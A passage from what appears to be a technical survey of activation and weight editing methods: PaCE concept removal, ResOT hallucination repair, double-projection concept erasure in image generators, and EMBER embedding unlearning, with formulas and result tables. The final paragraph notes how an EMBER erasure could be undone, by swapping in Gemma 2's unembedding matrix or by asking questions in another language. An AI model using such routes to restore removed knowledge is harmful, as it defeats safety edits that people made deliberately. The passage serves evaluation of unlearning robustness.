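The oblique version requires knowing the other concepts. Luo and colleagues therefore built a dictionary D of 40,000 concept directions from sentences written by GPT-4, and had GPT-4 sort the concepts into benign and undesirable ones for each task. While the model runs, PaCE finds coefficients c that minimise

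½‖z − Dc‖² + a penalty on the size of the coefficients,

where z is the activation. The penalty favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. It is necessary because so many directions in a few thousand dimensions can produce the same activation in infinitely many ways. PaCE then subtracts the undesirable terms and keeps everything else, including whatever the dictionary failed to explain. With only undesirable directions in the dictionary and no penalty, the procedure would be an ordinary orthogonal projection.

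The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The first three columns give scores for non-negative sentiment in answers about groups defined by gender, occupation and nationality.

| Edit | Gender | Occupation | Nationality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 43.4 |
| Orthogonal projection | 54.9 | 75.1 | 60.1 | 34.1 |
| PaCE | 66.2 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 38.4 |

The sentiment scores do not isolate the benefit of oblique projection, because PaCE removed 50 undesirable concepts while the orthogonal projection removed only "harmful". In a related test on harmful answers, extending PaCE's removals to the top 50 concepts raised its safety score from 65.1% to 76.5%, the largest gain from any part of the design. The MMLU scores are better evidence for the geometric argument, since PaCE did less damage despite removing more concepts. PaCE also increased the model's average time per response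 from 12.4 to 44.8 seconds.

### Repairing hallucinations in the residual subspace

PaCE still sets the unwanted coefficients to zero, and zero may not be a normal value for a good answer. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the image, an error called object hallucination. The paper's method, ResOT, finds directions linked to hallucination inside the residual subspace of faithful descriptions, then moves the activations towards the values that faithful descriptions have there.

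ResOT needs a set of images that each have a faithful and a hallucinated description. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000. For each of the layers from 16 to 31, they collected the activation at the end of every description and found the subspace in three steps:

1. Compute the top r singular vectors of the faithful activations and put them into the columns of B_F. Do the same for the hallucinated activations to get B_H.
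2. Remove the part of the hallucinated directions that lies in the main faithful subspace: B_res = (I − B_F B_Fᵀ)B_H.
3. Keep the top k left singular vectors of B_res as the columns of U.

Every column of U is perpendicular to the strongest faithful directions, so edits along U don't change the activation's component along those directions. U spans only a small part of the faithful residual subspace. Zhao and colleagues tried between 8 and 128 directions, out of thousands, and performance declined above 32.

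The cut-off in step 1 could wrongly count harmless directions as hallucination directions. If r is 32, for example, a direction that ranks 32nd among the hallucinated activations and 33rd among the faithful ones would count. The directions found this way still helped tell the two kinds of description apart. On 1,000 pairs that weren't used to find them, a linear classifier at layer 24 reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 75.9% in a subspace built in the style of Nullu, an earlier deletion method. Some of that accuracy may reflect writing style, since GPT-3.5 wrote the hallucinated descriptions and the faithful ones came from another dataset.

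ResOT then describes each group's components along U by a mean and a covariance matrix, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution. Optimal transport gives the map that turns one Gaussian into the other while moving the points as little as possible on average. In one dimension, the map is

T(z) = μ_F + (σ_F / σ_H)(z − μ_H),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the faithful (F) and hallucinated (H) components.

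A gate sets how much of this movement to apply, from 0 to 1. It compares how probable z is under the two Gaussians, and its output is close to 1 when z looks hallucinated. Suppose the faithful components have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the hallucinated ones have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. At full strength, the edits are as follows.

| Component before | After deletion | After transport | Gate | After gated transport |
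|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The last row shows why the gate is useful. A value of 1 is exactly average for a faithful description, but without the gate, the map would still move it to 0.

Zhao and colleagues prove that deletion cannot reproduce the faithful distribution if faithful descriptions also have components along the deleted directions. They measure the mismatch with the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest mean squared movement that turns one distribution into another. In the example, this distance is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5 before any edit, 1² + 1² = 2 after deletion (the mean square of the faithful components), and zero after ungated transport. Deletion can also increase the distance. If the hallucinated components had mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, the distance would be 0.25 before the edit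 and still 2 after deletion.

The next table shows the effects of the subspace and the edit separately for LLaVA-1.5, which described 500 photographs. BLEU-1 measures how many of a description's words appear in human-written captions.

| Subspace | Edit | Descriptions with invented objects | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.4% | 0.174 |
| Random | Transport | 51.6% | 0.175 |
| Nullu-style | Transport | 42.4% | 0.168 |
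| Residual | Deletion | 37.8% | 0.190 |
| Residual | Shift of the mean only | 32.0% | 0.214 |
| Residual | Transport | 29.2% | 0.227 |
| Residual | Gated transport | 29.2% | 0.233 |

Deletion in the residual subspace reduced hallucination by 13.6 points, and replacing deletion with transport reduced it by another 8.6. Most of the second reduction came from moving the mean to its faithful value instead of to zero. Similarly, language models still work when their massive activations are set to average values, but not when they are set to zero. Transport with the gate also scored higher than deletion on MME, a broad test of image understanding (1,819 versus 1,785).

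In the full comparison, 39.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still contained invented objects with Nullu. For mPLUG-Owl2, the share fell from 56.8% to 41.2% with Nullu and 30.2% with ResOT. The improvement was smaller for InstructBLIP, where the share fell from 46.2% to 44.0% with Nullu and 39.8% with ResOT.

Shorter descriptions could improve both measures in the table, because they tend to contain fewer invented objects and are more like the short human captions. GPT-4o rated LLaVA-1.5's descriptions as slightly less detailed after the edit (down from 6.09 to 5.81 out of 10). But on another test, the share of real objects that the model mentioned fell only from 48.7% to 48.2%, so leaving things out probably explains only a small part of the gain.

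Some of ResOT's assumptions hold only roughly. The components are not exactly Gaussian, especially far from the mean. The calibration also uses complete descriptions, while the edit acts on descriptions that the model is still generating. The edit slows LLaVA-1.5 by about 19%, whereas Nullu changes the weights in advance and adds almost no overhead when the model runs.

ResOT is also unsuitable for hiding information, because its ungated map can be undone, like the soft filter described earlier. The aim here is only to change the description, so this is not a drawback.

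### Erasing concepts from image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn the words of a prompt into embeddings, which attention layers multiply by weight matrices and then use to guide the picture. To erase a concept such as "golf ball", with embedding c, an engineer can change one of these matrices, W₀, so that it treats c like c*, the embedding of a harmless substitute such as "sphere". It is difficult to do this without affecting other concepts.

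An earlier method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), balances the two aims by least squares, much as MEMIT does for facts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, replace the balance with two projections:

1. **Choose the substitute.** Project c onto a "safe" subspace spanned by harmless concepts, and use the result as c*.
2. **Protect other concepts.** Put the embeddings to keep into the columns of a matrix K, and require the weight change to satisfy ΔWK = 0. This is AlphaEdit's null-space constraint applied to concepts instead of facts.

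Let P project onto the directions perpendicular to every column of K. The smallest change that meets the requirement and gives c the output of c* is

ΔW = W₀(c* − c)(Pc)ᵀ / ‖Pc‖².

Multiplying the weight change by c gives W₀(c* − c), as required, and multiplying it by any protected embedding gives zero. As with AlphaEdit, protecting these concepts requires a larger change to the weights. The change must grow as c gets closer to the protected concepts, because Pc gets shorter.

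This constraint can hold exactly, unlike AlphaEdit's, because a short list of concepts leaves many dimensions free. With a long list, Zhang and colleagues protect only the top k left singular vectors of K. They prove that the output for any protected embedding p then changes by at most

‖ΔWp‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ σₖ₊₁,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length one, and σₖ₊₁ is the first discarded singular value of K. The reason is that ΔW acts only on the part of p outside the protected directions, and that part is no longer than σₖ₊₁. If the singular values are 10, 4 and 0.2, k is 2 and ‖ΔW‖ is 3, no protected output changes by more than 0.6.

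Protecting more directions does not always tighten the bound, because it lowers σₖ₊₁ but also shortens Pc, which makes ΔW larger. The bound also applies only to the output of one matrix, so it does not measure how much the finished picture changes.

Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked the results with an image classifier. They compared their method with UCE, ConceptPrune (which removes neurons linked to the concept) and AGE (which uses adversarial training). The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell for the other nine objects.

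| Generator | Method | Erased object still recognised | Loss on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 85.9% | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ConceptPrune | 5.7% | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| FLUX | None | 90.6% | 0 |
| FLUX | UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| FLUX | Double projection | 1.0% | 0.6 |

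UCE's weaker erasure on Stable Diffusion comes almost entirely from two objects, golf balls and cassette players. Zhang and colleagues trace both failures to UCE's code, which uses only the last token of a concept's name. On the other eight objects, the two methods erased nearly equally well, with UCE leaving 1.3% recognisable and double projection 0.8%. Double projection's advantage in preservation remains on those eight objects, where the average loss was 5.0 points for UCE and 1.9 for double projection.

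These results mainly test the second projection. In the main object tests, the safe subspace contained a single substitute chosen in advance, such as "temple" for "church", so there were no alternatives for the first projection to select from.

Double projection still did some damage to Stable Diffusion, although the theorem guarantees none for protected embeddings. The text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes in information from neighbouring words, so the embedding of "church" in a real prompt differs slightly from the protected one. Zhang and colleagues edited FLUX's embeddings before these steps, which may explain why FLUX was damaged less.

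### Knowledge that returns after retraining

A model can fail to answer questions about an erased topic even though its weights still contain much of the knowledge. Researchers test for this with relearning, in which they train the edited model on a few paragraphs about the topic and measure how much of its accuracy returns.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that knowledge returns partly because most erasure methods edit only the feed-forward blocks. The table of token embeddings at the start of the model also holds information, such as the link between "Hogwarts" and Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, removes it in four steps:

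1. Collect 300 sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones, and take the embeddings of all their tokens.
2. Approximate each embedding as a sum of shared directions, e ≈ Σ yᵢzᵢ, where each direction zᵢ may contribute to only 1% of the tokens.
3. Select directions that contribute much more to tokens found only in the topic sentences than to tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks that the selected directions fit the topic.
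4. Subtract δ Σ yᵢzᵢ, summed over the selected directions, from the embeddings of the topic's own tokens. The setting δ controls the strength.

This operation subtracts an estimated contribution and can leave a component along zᵢ, so it is not strictly a projection. Like PaCE, it removes one term of a sum and leaves the overlapping terms intact.

Suslik and colleagues erased 18 topics, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, and added EMBER to three other methods. RMU trains the model so that its activations for the topic become random vectors, and CRISP trains it to suppress features that are active on the topic. SNMF finds such features in the feed-forward blocks and, like ProFS, projects them out of the weights. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model scored 84.4% before erasure, and guessing would score 25%.

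| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

A little training restored most of the accuracy lost under RMU alone, although RMU had seemed to erase the topics completely. EMBER roughly halved that recovery, and the combination with SNMF limited it to about six points. On Gemma 2 2B, EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP.

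The edit's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. EMBER alone lowered Llama's accuracy to 45.8%, while random noise of comparable size, added to the same tokens, lowered it only to 76.9%.

The results were more mixed when the models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER to RMU raised Llama's accuracy on erased topics from 4.2% to 8.1%, so the erasure became slightly weaker. But accuracy on similar topics that the model should have retained rose from 44.9% to 56.4%, still well below the original 79.3%.

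EMBER changed at most 174 tokens in Llama, about 0.14% of its vocabulary, but the side effects on those tokens can be serious. After EMBER and SNMF were used together to remove Valentine's Day from a Llama model, it could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Words that belong almost exclusively to the removed topic were the most likely to cause such failures. More general words often remained usable. For example, a Gemma model with Harry Potter removed could still identify Prince Harry.

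Resistance to relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. EMBER may only make it harder to retrieve, by changing the embeddings of the tokens that normally trigger it. Suslik and colleagues point out that this change could be undone in models such as Gemma 2, which start with identical embedding and unembedding matrices. EMBER edits only the embedding matrix, so someone with access to the weights could replace it with a copy of the unembedding matrix. Questions in another language might also avoid the edited tokens, because these were chosen from English text.
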